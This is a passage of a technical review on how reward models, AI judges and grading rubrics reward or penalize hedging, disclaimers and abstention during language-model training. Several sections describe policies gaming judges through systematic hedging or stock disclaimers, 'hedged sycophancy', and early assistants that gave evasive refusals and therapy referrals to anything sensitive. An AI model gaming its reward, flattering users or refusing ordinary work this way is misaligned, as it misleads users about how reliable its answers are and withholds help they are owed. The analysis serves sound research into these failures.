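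The penalty for hedging can be larger when correctness doesn't settle the choice. In a further experiment, Llama 3 70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither might be correct. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons with plain responses, but 22.8% when its responses contained hedges. That drop of almost 36 points compares with a 16.5-point fall in the same judge's score on pairs with exactly one correct response. Many preference pairs have two acceptable answers, so wording may matter more in training data than tests with a right answer suggest.

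The same study gave 100 of the question-and-answer items to human judges, three for each type of wording. Their accuracy was practically the same for hedged answers (87.0%) as for plain and boosted ones (87.3%). But the judges graded answers against a reference, which is easier and more objective than choosing the response they like better. The result shows that people can disregard a hedge when they know the correct answer, but it doesn't show what labelers do when they don't know it.

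A later paper, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), found a similar bias when several language models scored job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model favored the confident ones. Three methods for removing the bias narrowed the gap for some models but left it unchanged or widened it for others. Interviewers may have some reason to value confidence, so these results are weaker evidence of error than EMBER's.

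Caveats can also lower reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes training that rewarded a policy based on feedback from users it could exploit. Many of the low-reward responses contained cautious advice, a refusal or a referral to a professional such as a therapist. The researchers noticed this pattern while reading the responses whose reward was hardest to explain, so the pattern suggests a penalty on caution but does not measure it.

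These results mean that replacing human labelers with an AI judge could add a penalty on hedging that the human labels barely had. The penalty would be far larger with Llama 3 8B as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Written rules for judges

Some developers give the AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. A rubric can include an explicit rule on hedging, whereas people have to test a reward model to learn how it scores hedging.

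The best-known example is in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing, the model generates several responses, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs against a rubric. The core criteria favor short, clear and relevant answers. Responses should avoid flattery and commentary on the conversation itself, and should offer "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice.

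Moonshot adds prescriptive rules meant to stop the policy from getting reward through tricks. Under the two rules printed in the appendix, a response must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good.

In the limitations section that follows, Moonshot warns that the rubric may favor confident answers even on ambiguous or subjective questions. It attributes this to the preference for a single, direct answer and to the prescriptive rules, which it says prohibit disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong". But neither of the two printed rules contains such a ban. The rule against self-justification covers praise of one's own answer, which is nearly the opposite of "I might be wrong". Either the printed list is incomplete or the limitations section describes a different version of the rules.

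It is unclear whether Kimi K2's critic was explicitly instructed to penalize hedges. The core criteria alone could have led it to do so, because a hedge adds words and makes an answer less decisive. But the critic can weigh most criteria against its own judgment. Moonshot also keeps updating it with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which might make it better at spotting confident errors. Moonshot's warning is a prediction about the rubric and includes no measurement of how often the trained model hedges.

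A penalty on hedging can also be deliberate and well motivated. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, with a judge that compares the claims in each caption. Policies could game this judge by hedging systematically, so the method includes a penalty:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of uncertain phrases in the caption, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. The constant $c$ is 0.1, so each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The allowance lets a few uncertain phrases go unpenalized, but the formula doesn't account for whether the uncertainty was justified. A policy that hedges eight claims because the photograph is blurry loses as much reward as one that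 hedges eight claims just to be safe.

Automatic rubric writing could remove credit for hedging in a less visible way. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that drafts criteria for each prompt and then removes the bad ones. It removes a criterion if an AI assessor flags it as one that an evasive or weak response could satisfy, or if a weaker model's responses pass it more often than a stronger model's by more than 10 points.

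Both rules make sense as defenses against empty answers. But an evasive response can easily meet the criterion "acknowledges that the evidence is mixed", so the first rule could remove that criterion even when a good response should meet it. And if weaker models hedge more, the second rule would tend to remove criteria that reward hedging, whatever their merit. The results of Zhou and colleagues offer a hint that weaker models do hedge more, since two of the smaller models used more hedges than boosters, while most of the larger ones did the reverse.

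Rubrics can also reward hedging that fits the evidence. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria in several roles, then merges them into one rubric. The prompt for the linguist role calls for criteria on "appropriate hedging and certainty calibration", and another role, an AI researcher, distrusts confident claims without citations. A judge applying such criteria needs some idea of whether the answer is right before it can decide whether a hedge is appropriate.

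### Whether vagueness is hedging

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that preference models overrate vague answers. This seems to contradict the study in which reward models penalized doubt, and it would if vagueness were a form of hedging.

The experiment used 100 questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. Both versions in each pair were rewritten so that rewriting itself would not affect the comparison. The three researchers labeled the pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. They agreed well with one another, but they knew what the study was about. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the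 pairs. Three AI judges also favored vague answers more than the researchers did.

In the rewriting prompt, a "vague" answer is a broader, higher-level one that touches on many aspects without much detail on any of them. The prompt does not request expressions of doubt. In the paper's example, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version lists four claims without hedging any of them: that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

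Vagueness differs from hedging, though both can protect a writer from error. "The Suez Canal opened in the nineteenth century" is vaguer than "I think it opened in 1869", but it sounds more confident. The vague statement is safe because it claims less, while the hedged one gives a precise date and marks it as doubtful, which is more useful to a reader who can look it up. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

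The two findings may reinforce each other. If a reward model scores hedges low and broad claims high, a policy that is unsure of a date can get a higher reward by omitting the date than by hedging it. Its answers would then contain fewer hedges and less information. Nobody in these studies trained a policy to test this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found some evidence that reward models magnify weak signals. They measured how strongly five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) predicted preferences on the same controlled pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Hedging was not among the five, but the result makes it more plausible that the OpenAssistant model's large penalty on hedges came from a small gap in the labels.

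Hedge words can also serve purposes other than expressing doubt, and judges sometimes favor them when they do. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models choose between a well-reasoned response and one that tells the user what they want to hear. One pattern they identified in the models' mistakes is "hedged sycophancy", in which cautious phrasing avoids a disagreement. In their example, a user who is burning out asks whether their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The sycophantic response finds "some truth" in the manager's view and suggests that a middle ground could be possible. A judge would be right to penalize these hedges because they hide a disagreement.

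### When a penalty on hedging is justified

Penalizing hedges is sometimes reasonable. If an answer is correct and the judge knows it, a hedge makes the answer worse. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Paris" doesn't help a user who asks for the capital of France. Fein and colleagues accept this, since their ranking puts the direct correct answer first. A reward that never penalized hedges would let a policy hedge every answer, and users could no more tell which answers were uncertain than if it hedged none.

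The objection justifies a penalty on hedging correct answers, but a sound reward also needs a gain from hedging wrong ones. Let $a$ be the reward that a correct answer loses when the policy hedges it, and $b$ the reward that a wrong answer gains. If the policy's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, a hedge changes the expected reward by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,a$$

When $a$ and $b$ are positive, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the probability $p$ that the answer is right is below $b/(a+b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, that threshold is 50%. If $b$ is three times as large as $a$, it is 75%. In both cases, the reward favors hedging when the policy is unsure and answering plainly when it isn't.

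If $b$ is negative, the hedge loses reward at every value of $p$, so a policy maximizes its reward by never hedging, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong. Fein and colleagues found a negative $b$ for most questions in 19 of their 20 combinations, meaning that the direct version of the wrong answer scored higher than the hedged one. Leng and colleagues similarly found that rejected responses scored higher when they stated greater confidence.

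The objection also depends on the reward model being able to tell whether an answer is right. Fein and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions by whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first when no answer was hedged. If the penalty came from recognizing correct answers, it should shrink on questions the reward model gets wrong. For the top Skywork model on MMLU, it hardly shrank. The direct version of the correct answer scored higher than the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions the reward model got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong.

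The AllenAI model's scores on PlausibleQA were much more sensible. It scored the direct version higher 84.6% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and only 23.5% of the time when it couldn't. So a reward model's treatment of hedging can depend on whether it can identify the correct answer, though this model's did on only one of the four question sets. Fein and colleagues also removed most of the penalty with little loss of general accuracy, which suggests that reward models don't need it to identify good answers.

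A judge who must choose between two finished answers about an unfamiliar subject, and can't check either, is right to treat a hedge as evidence against an answer. Hedged answers are wrong more often, as the figures of 32% and 53% from Zhou and colleagues show.

When the judge's preference for unhedged answers becomes a training signal, it rewards the policy for deleting "I think", which is far easier than finding the correct date. Once the policy has learned to do this, its wrong answers no longer carry the hedges that helped identify them, so the absence of a hedge no longer justifies the judge's preference.

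## Rewards that encourage hedges and disclaimers

When asked simple questions, the largest version of InstructGPT sometimes replied that there was no one answer and listed several possibilities, even though the context made one answer fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions partly caused this hedging. They had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge, so the contractors may have ranked hedged responses higher. The reward model would then have learned to score hedged responses higher, and the policy would have learned to produce them.

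Ouyang and colleagues suspected this but did not run a controlled test. They noticed the behavior while trying out the finished model. The same contractors also wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the behavior could have started there, before any reward model existed. To test the explanation, developers would have to have two groups of contractors rank the same responses, give only one group the humility instruction, and then train a policy on each group's labels. In the public preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, two of them from OpenAI, annotators mildly preferred plain text, so human labels don't reward hedging in general.

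### Harmlessness labels and evasive answers

Labels about harm can reward caution even if nobody tells the labelers to reward it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two sets of labels for an early assistant. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. Training then treated the other response as better.

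This procedure favors refusals. "I can't answer that" will rarely be the more harmful of two responses, so it is nearly always preferred. Bai and colleagues thought that such a reply was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. It is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognize a sensitive request. A thoughtful reply that explains the problem with the request is harder to learn, and the labels contained few examples of one because the crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at each turn, which made their conversations worse as they went on.

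Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. The policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the labeled data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

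Such refusals and caveats can become more common without any change in how firmly the model states facts.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tried to remove this evasiveness by replacing the human harmlessness labels with AI-generated ones. They reported that the resulting model was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected to a harmful request.

Bai and colleagues also changed the instructions for the people who compared the finished policies, telling them to prefer the response that engaged with the request when two were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness rating of a policy trained on the older human labels fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive, which the new evaluators would have marked down. But Anthropic had also switched to a different pool of workers, so the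 instruction may not account for the whole difference from earlier ratings.

Training on AI labels led to a different kind of boilerplate. When overtrained, the policy became too harsh or added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to provocative prompts. One such response, to a question about racial superiority, uses a booster to call the idea "completely false" and then reassures the user at length with stock phrases. Cautious boilerplate and firm wording can therefore increase together.

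When Bai and colleagues had the AI judge reason in writing before it chose, it put nearly all the probability on one response, and training on those labels made the policy's responses more extreme. They got better results by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%. The score gap that best fits a label is the log of its odds, which is 4.6 at 99% and 0.4 at 60%. The limit therefore reduces how much reward the policy can gain from any one feature that the judge favors.

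### A preference for hedges that came with politeness

These papers describe models from 2022, and their explanations for the extra caution are mostly informal. More recently, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) measured a reward model before and after it developed a preference for hedge words, although hedging was not the paper's subject. The experiment tested whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice in one field would also prefer it in others. Puri and Prakash trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labeled as preferred.

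The politer answers also differed in other ways. The first two rows below give the averages, and the third follows from them:

| Per answer | Politer (chosen) | Other (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge words | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 |
| Hedge words per 100 tokens | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Puri and Prakash then used the reward model to score 799 new pairs of advice responses, one harmful and one sound. They compared the model's margin, the gap between its two scores, with the difference in the number of hedge words. The rank correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after the politeness training. The labels were meant to reward politeness, so the preference for hedge words was unintended.

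The reward-model loss makes such side effects likely. Consider a very simple reward model that only counts hedge words and multiplies the count by a weight $w$, which starts at zero. If the chosen answer has $\Delta h$ more hedge words than the rejected one, the loss and its slope at the start are

$$L = -\log \sigma(w\,\Delta h), \qquad \left.\frac{dL}{dw}\right|_{w=0} = -\frac{\Delta h}{2}$$

The average $\Delta h$ in the control data is 1.62, so the average slope is −0.81. Because the slope is negative, raising $w$ lowers the loss, and training starts by rewarding hedge words, whatever the reason for the labels. A real reward model can also represent politeness itself, but if polite answers nearly always contain more hedge words, the data contain little information for separating the two.

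A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and some of the increase may be due to length. The politer answers were 29% longer, which accounts for most of their extra hedge words, as the third row of the table shows. The original reward model already tended to score longer responses higher. The count is also a poor measure of doubt, because hedge words can simply soften the tone. In one of the study's harmful examples, the response tells a user with credit card debt that they "might want to hold off" on a retirement plan to which their employer would contribute. The user can't tell from the word "might" that this is bad advice.

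The new preference may have made the reward model more likely to favor harmful responses. The original reward model never scored the harmful response above the sound one on the 799 pairs, while the politeness-trained model did so on 9.5% of them. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedge words could explain this, because the harmful responses contained more of them (3.40 against 2.63). They also suggest that the model may have learned to favor reassurance, since the politer answers in the training data were often vaguer and the harmful responses were more reassuring. They did not train a policy on this reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy's answers would contain more hedges.

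### Developers' published norms

Developers also ask for honesty about uncertainty in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a revision on October 29, 2026 that organizes its guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

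KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revision also dropped most of the detailed rules on style, which is now supposed to depend more on what users prefer. The number of caveats in an answer is partly a matter of style and partly of honesty, so the two changes could conflict. For example, a user may want blunt answers to questions on which the model has good reason to be unsure. The revision may make little difference in practice, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

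Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* notes that its honesty standards include being "calibrated". A third-party summary, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says the risk of a model being unhelpful or overly cautious is as serious as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest. Together, these standards support hedges that reflect real doubt and oppose disclaimers that only protect the developer.

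A published norm is different from a training reward, and it affects the policy only to the extent that example answers, labelers, reward models or AI judges apply it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays "a crucial role in our training process", but that alone doesn't reveal how much reward a hedge gains or loses. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick). Moonshot's rubric for Kimi K2 is closer to a reward, because a critic compared responses against it during training.

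Calibration is especially hard to turn into a reward because it depends on how often the model is right across all the answers in which it uses the same phrase. A judge who reads "I think it was 1869" can check the date, but can't tell from one response, or a pair of them, how often the model is right when it says "I think." A judge told to reward calibrated answers may therefore reward answers that merely sound careful, much as Ouyang and colleagues suspected their labelers did.

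### Rubrics and medical answers

Medical questions make it hard to write a simple rule about caveats. Puri and Prakash instructed the language model that wrote their sound medical answers not to default to "see a doctor" where a direct answer was safe. Yet in one of their pairs, about a two-year-old who has had a first seizure with a fever, the sound answer tells the parent that a medical professional must see the child that day, while the harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. A rule that penalized every referral would favor the harmful answer here, but rewarding them all would bring back the boilerplate of 2022.

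Grading rubrics can create the second problem. In the usual setup, which Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe, an AI judge checks a response $y$ against $K$ criteria, and the reward is the share that the response meets:

$$r(y) = \frac{\text{number of criteria that } y \text{ meets}}{K}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has five criteria and one of them is "acknowledges uncertainty". A stock sentence such as "Every case is different, so this may not apply to you" could meet that criterion and add 0.2 to the reward, whether the rest of the answer is right or wrong.

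In the previous section's formula for the change in expected reward from a hedge, $(1-p)\,b - p\,a$, the loss $a$ on a correct answer is now −0.2 and the gain $b$ on a wrong one is 0.2:

$$(1-p)\times 0.2 + p \times 0.2 = 0.2$$

The result is the same at every $p$, so the policy gets the most reward by hedging every answer, including those it is almost certain to get right.

A more specific criterion, such as "States that the dose depends on the child's weight," is harder to satisfy with a stock sentence because the response must identify what is uncertain and why.

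Li and colleagues' method changes the criteria during training. A judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the judge finds that the response meets a criterion only superficially, it rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any response that breaks a ban gets a reward of zero. In the example above, a stock disclaimer that earned 0.2 early in training could later reduce the whole reward to zero. That would stop the boilerplate, but if the judge couldn't tell a stock disclaimer from a necessary one, the ban would also teach the policy to leave out warnings that patients need. Li and colleagues report better scores on tests of response quality and instruction following, but these scores don't show how the method affects hedging.

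### Opposite preferences in one reward model

The same reward model can favor disclaimers on sensitive topics and penalize hedges on factual questions. In their first paper, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Models trained on only one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Models trained on a mixture learned to predict both, and larger models did so more reliably. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply a different standard to each kind. Such a model could give "I can't answer that" a high score after a request for help with a bank robbery and a low score after a question about the Suez Canal.

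Newer reward models also seem to score hedges differently in different settings. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding a hedge to a correct answer cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by 27 points. Puri and Prakash started from a Skywork model of the same size, and before they trained it, its scores on advice had almost no relation to the number of hedge words. But the tests differed in more than topic, because Fein and colleagues added a strong phrase of doubt to a one-line answer, while Puri and Prakash counted hedge words in responses of about 175 tokens. A direct test would add the same hedges and disclaimers to factual, medical and emotional answers and score them all with one reward model.

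A policy trained on such a reward could lose hedges in its factual answers and gain disclaimers in its advice. These changes might cancel out in an overall count of cautious phrases. The balance can also shift as developers revise their labels and rubrics. Medical disclaimers had nearly disappeared by 2025, so current rewards may no longer favor them as the labels of 2022 did.

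## How optimization enlarges a small preference about hedging

Training makes hedges more common when hedged answers get a higher reward than plain ones, and less common when they get a lower reward. The size of the change depends on how large the reward difference is relative to the KL penalty.

### When hedging pays

Let a correct answer earn a reward of $a$ if it is plain and $b$ if it is hedged, and let a wrong answer earn $c$ if it is hedged and $d$ if it is plain. (In earlier sections $a$ and $b$ stood for a loss and a gain, but here all four letters stand for rewards.) As before, if a hedge lowers the reward of a correct answer ($a > b$) and raises that of a wrong one ($c > d$), it pays when the policy's chance $p$ of being right is low enough:

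$$p < \frac{c-d}{(c-d)+(a-b)}$$

Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 0.7$, $c = -0.5$ and $d = -1$, which follow the ranking Fein and colleagues proposed. A hedge lowers the reward by 0.3 on a correct answer and raises it by 0.5 on a wrong one, so the threshold is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. When the policy is 90% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.80 for a plain answer and 0.58 for a hedged one. When it is 40% likely to be right, the averages are −0.20 and −0.02.

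A policy that maximized this reward would hedge exactly when its chance of being right was below 62.5%, even though the reward doesn't measure calibration. A reader could then infer from a hedge that the answer was doubtful.

### When the judge misses errors

That result assumes a judge who recognizes every wrong answer. Suppose instead that the judge catches a share $q$ of the errors and scores the rest as if they were correct. A hedge on a wrong answer now gains $c-d$ only if the judge catches the error, and otherwise loses $a-b$. The threshold becomes

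$$p < 1 - \frac{a-b}{q\,\big[(c-d)+(a-b)\big]}$$

With the rewards from the example, this is $1 - 0.375/q$:

| Share of errors caught | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 37.5% or less | Never |

Hedging raises the policy's expected reward only if the judge is more than 37.5% likely to mark the answer wrong. If the judge catches a smaller share of errors than that, even a policy that can identify its wrong answers gets more reward on average by stating them plainly.

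A reward model copied from the SFT model may catch the smallest share of errors on the questions where hedges matter most, because it may lack the same facts that the policy lacks. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models to classify answers as correct or incorrect. They varied the labels only on unfamiliar examples, which required knowledge the pretrained model lacked. The reward model tended to score any unfamiliar answer as correct when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and as incorrect when they were all incorrect.

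A reward model that gives unfamiliar answers high scores by default misses most of their errors, so the policy gains little reward by hedging on them. Kang and colleagues also trained policies to write biographies and plot summaries, and found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones. Reward models that avoided overestimating rewards for unfamiliar text led to more factual writing.

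### Grading that rewards guessing

Some graders give no credit for admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes grading that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If the question is someone's birthday, even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

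Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response with invented facts. Several of the nine also use a language model to check answers against a reference, and it may accept some wrong answers.

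OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article with the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

Under right-or-wrong grading, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. Deducting only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 20.7 to 20.25 per 100 questions. The two models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show which part of training made gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain more.

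Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its formula.) Because the question states the target, one model can do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. If the penalty were hidden, which model did best would depend on the penalty's value.

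This argument is about abstention and test scores, so it doesn't apply directly to hedging in training. It does apply if developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward, as they do on tasks with checkable answers, or choose between versions of a model by benchmark results. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, the researcher Mehul Damani says that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty". To fix this, his group adds a term to the reward that compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct.

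A hedged answer also differs from an abstention because it still gives the date. A grader that checks only the date scores hedged and plain answers the same. But if the grader sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its hedge, as GPT-4o did in the EMBER benchmark, hedging reduces the reward for correct answers without increasing it for wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of such rewards by training Llama 2 7B with PPO. The model answered trivia questions or four-option academic questions, and could also abstain. The reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability $p$ of being correct had an average reward of $5p - 3$. In one version, the reward for abstaining was also −3, so guessing was better whenever it had any chance of being right. In the other it was 0, so answering was better only when $p$ was above 60%. A blind guess among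 four options is right 25% of the time, for an average reward of −1.75, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second.

As questions became less familiar, the policy guessed more under the first reward and abstained more under the second. This is direct evidence that changing the reward for abstaining changes a policy's behavior, but only for rewards based on known answers. *TruthRL* (2026), which also rewards correct answers, penalizes false ones and accepts "I don't know", likewise reduced wrong answers on several benchmarks.

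### Hedges learned by imitation

The people or models that write example answers for supervised fine-tuning know different things from the model that imitates them. Suppose a writer knows 90% of the answers in some field and hedges the other 10%. A model that knows only half the answers but hedges equally often will state at least 40% of them plainly without knowing them. If the writer instead knows half the answers and hedges the rest, a model that knows 90% but hedges as often as the writer will needlessly hedge at least 40% of them.

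John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the first author of the PPO paper, made this argument in a 2023 talk summarized by the technology news site The Decoder. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example with that answer teaches it to use what it knows. But if it has never seen the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, an example that answers "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows.

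Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and extends it to models trained on another model's answers. A model trained to copy ChatGPT may make up answers to questions that ChatGPT can answer correctly, and may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

Kang and colleagues support the argument with experiments in which they fine-tuned a model on three versions of a trivia dataset. In the first version, every example gave the true answer, and the model produced more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. In the second, the answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third version had as many "I don't know" answers as the second but placed them at random. The model trained on it abstained about as often on familiar questions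 as on unfamiliar ones, so its abstentions did not indicate what it knew.

Schulman proposed using imitation to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The payoff threshold is one version of the boundary the policy would have to learn. Goldberg suggests a reward that is very high for correct answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for wrong answers, but warns that this reward is hard to get right.

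Commenters on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's SFT models made up facts less often than those trained further with RLHF. One replied that this held only for the largest model. The objection doesn't refute Goldberg's argument either way, because the argument assumes a reward that reliably penalizes invented answers, and InstructGPT's reward came from human rankings. According to The Decoder, Schulman pointed out that labelers may lack the information to check a claim and that RLHF rewards what sounds right.

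A ranking doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley-Terry formula produces a gap in score, but the gap reflects how consistently judges agree. If 95% of judges prefer "Paris" to "I think it's Paris", the best-fitting gap is 2.9. It is also 2.9 if 95% prefer a safe dose of a medicine to a dangerous one. Rankings can therefore give a trivial difference in phrasing the same weight as a serious error.

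### From a small gap to a large change

The objective for training the policy has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To apply this to hedging, let $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the share of responses that the reference model hedges, $h$ the share that the best policy hedges, and $\Delta$ the reward of a hedged response minus that of a plain one. If nothing else affects the reward, the odds of hedging change by a single factor:

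$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-h_{\mathrm{ref}}}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model hedges 30% of its responses and a hedge costs 0.5. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the hedge rate falls to 13.6%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, and the rate falls to 0.3%. The table adds some other gaps:

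| Reward gap (hedged minus plain) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20.6% | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| −0.2 | 26.0% | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| +0.2 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 76.0% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the gap is the same on every prompt, that the reference model hedges 30% of the time on each one, and that training reaches the exact optimum.

A reward model would learn a gap of −0.2 if judges preferred the plain answer only 55% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that mild preference removes more than four fifths of the hedges, because dividing by $\beta$ inside the exponential raises the judges' odds to the power $1/\beta$. The judges' odds of preferring the hedged answer are 45 to 55, or 0.82, and raising that to the tenth power gives about 0.13. A slight preference for hedges grows in the same way, as the last row shows.

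A score gap is therefore a poor guide to the trained policy unless $\beta$ is also known. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can produce policies that hedge at very different rates, because one spreads its scores more widely.

The payoff threshold and this formula fit together, but only with a further assumption. Taken literally, the formula lets the policy tell correct answers from wrong ones on every prompt, since it raises the probability of whatever earned more reward. Such a policy would have little reason to hedge. A real policy can't always tell, so consider a group of questions on which it has the same chance of being right, and suppose that training changes only its phrasing. The gap $\Delta$ is then the average effect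 of a hedge over the group. With the rewards from the earlier example, a starting rate of 30% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the best hedge rates are:

| Chance of being right | Judge catches every error | Judge catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 85% | 26% |

When the judge misses half the errors, the policy still hedges doubtful answers more often than safe ones, so a hedge remains informative. But the policy now states about three quarters of its doubtful answers without a hedge, so a reader can no longer assume an unhedged answer is safe.

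### Why real training runs differ

Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Lambert explains in his course slides that optimizing such a stand-in first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can take the result further from the goal. A run that stops early may therefore remove fewer hedges than the formula predicts.

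Training results can differ greatly from the formula's prediction. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with $\beta$ at 0.02. At that setting, even a reward gap of −0.2 would in theory reduce a hedge rate of 30% to 0.002%. Their reward model came from the Skywork family, which penalized hedges heavily in tests by Fein and colleagues. Yet the policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level until they added a length penalty. Stated confidence isn't the same as hedging, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to rely on the formula to predict training results.

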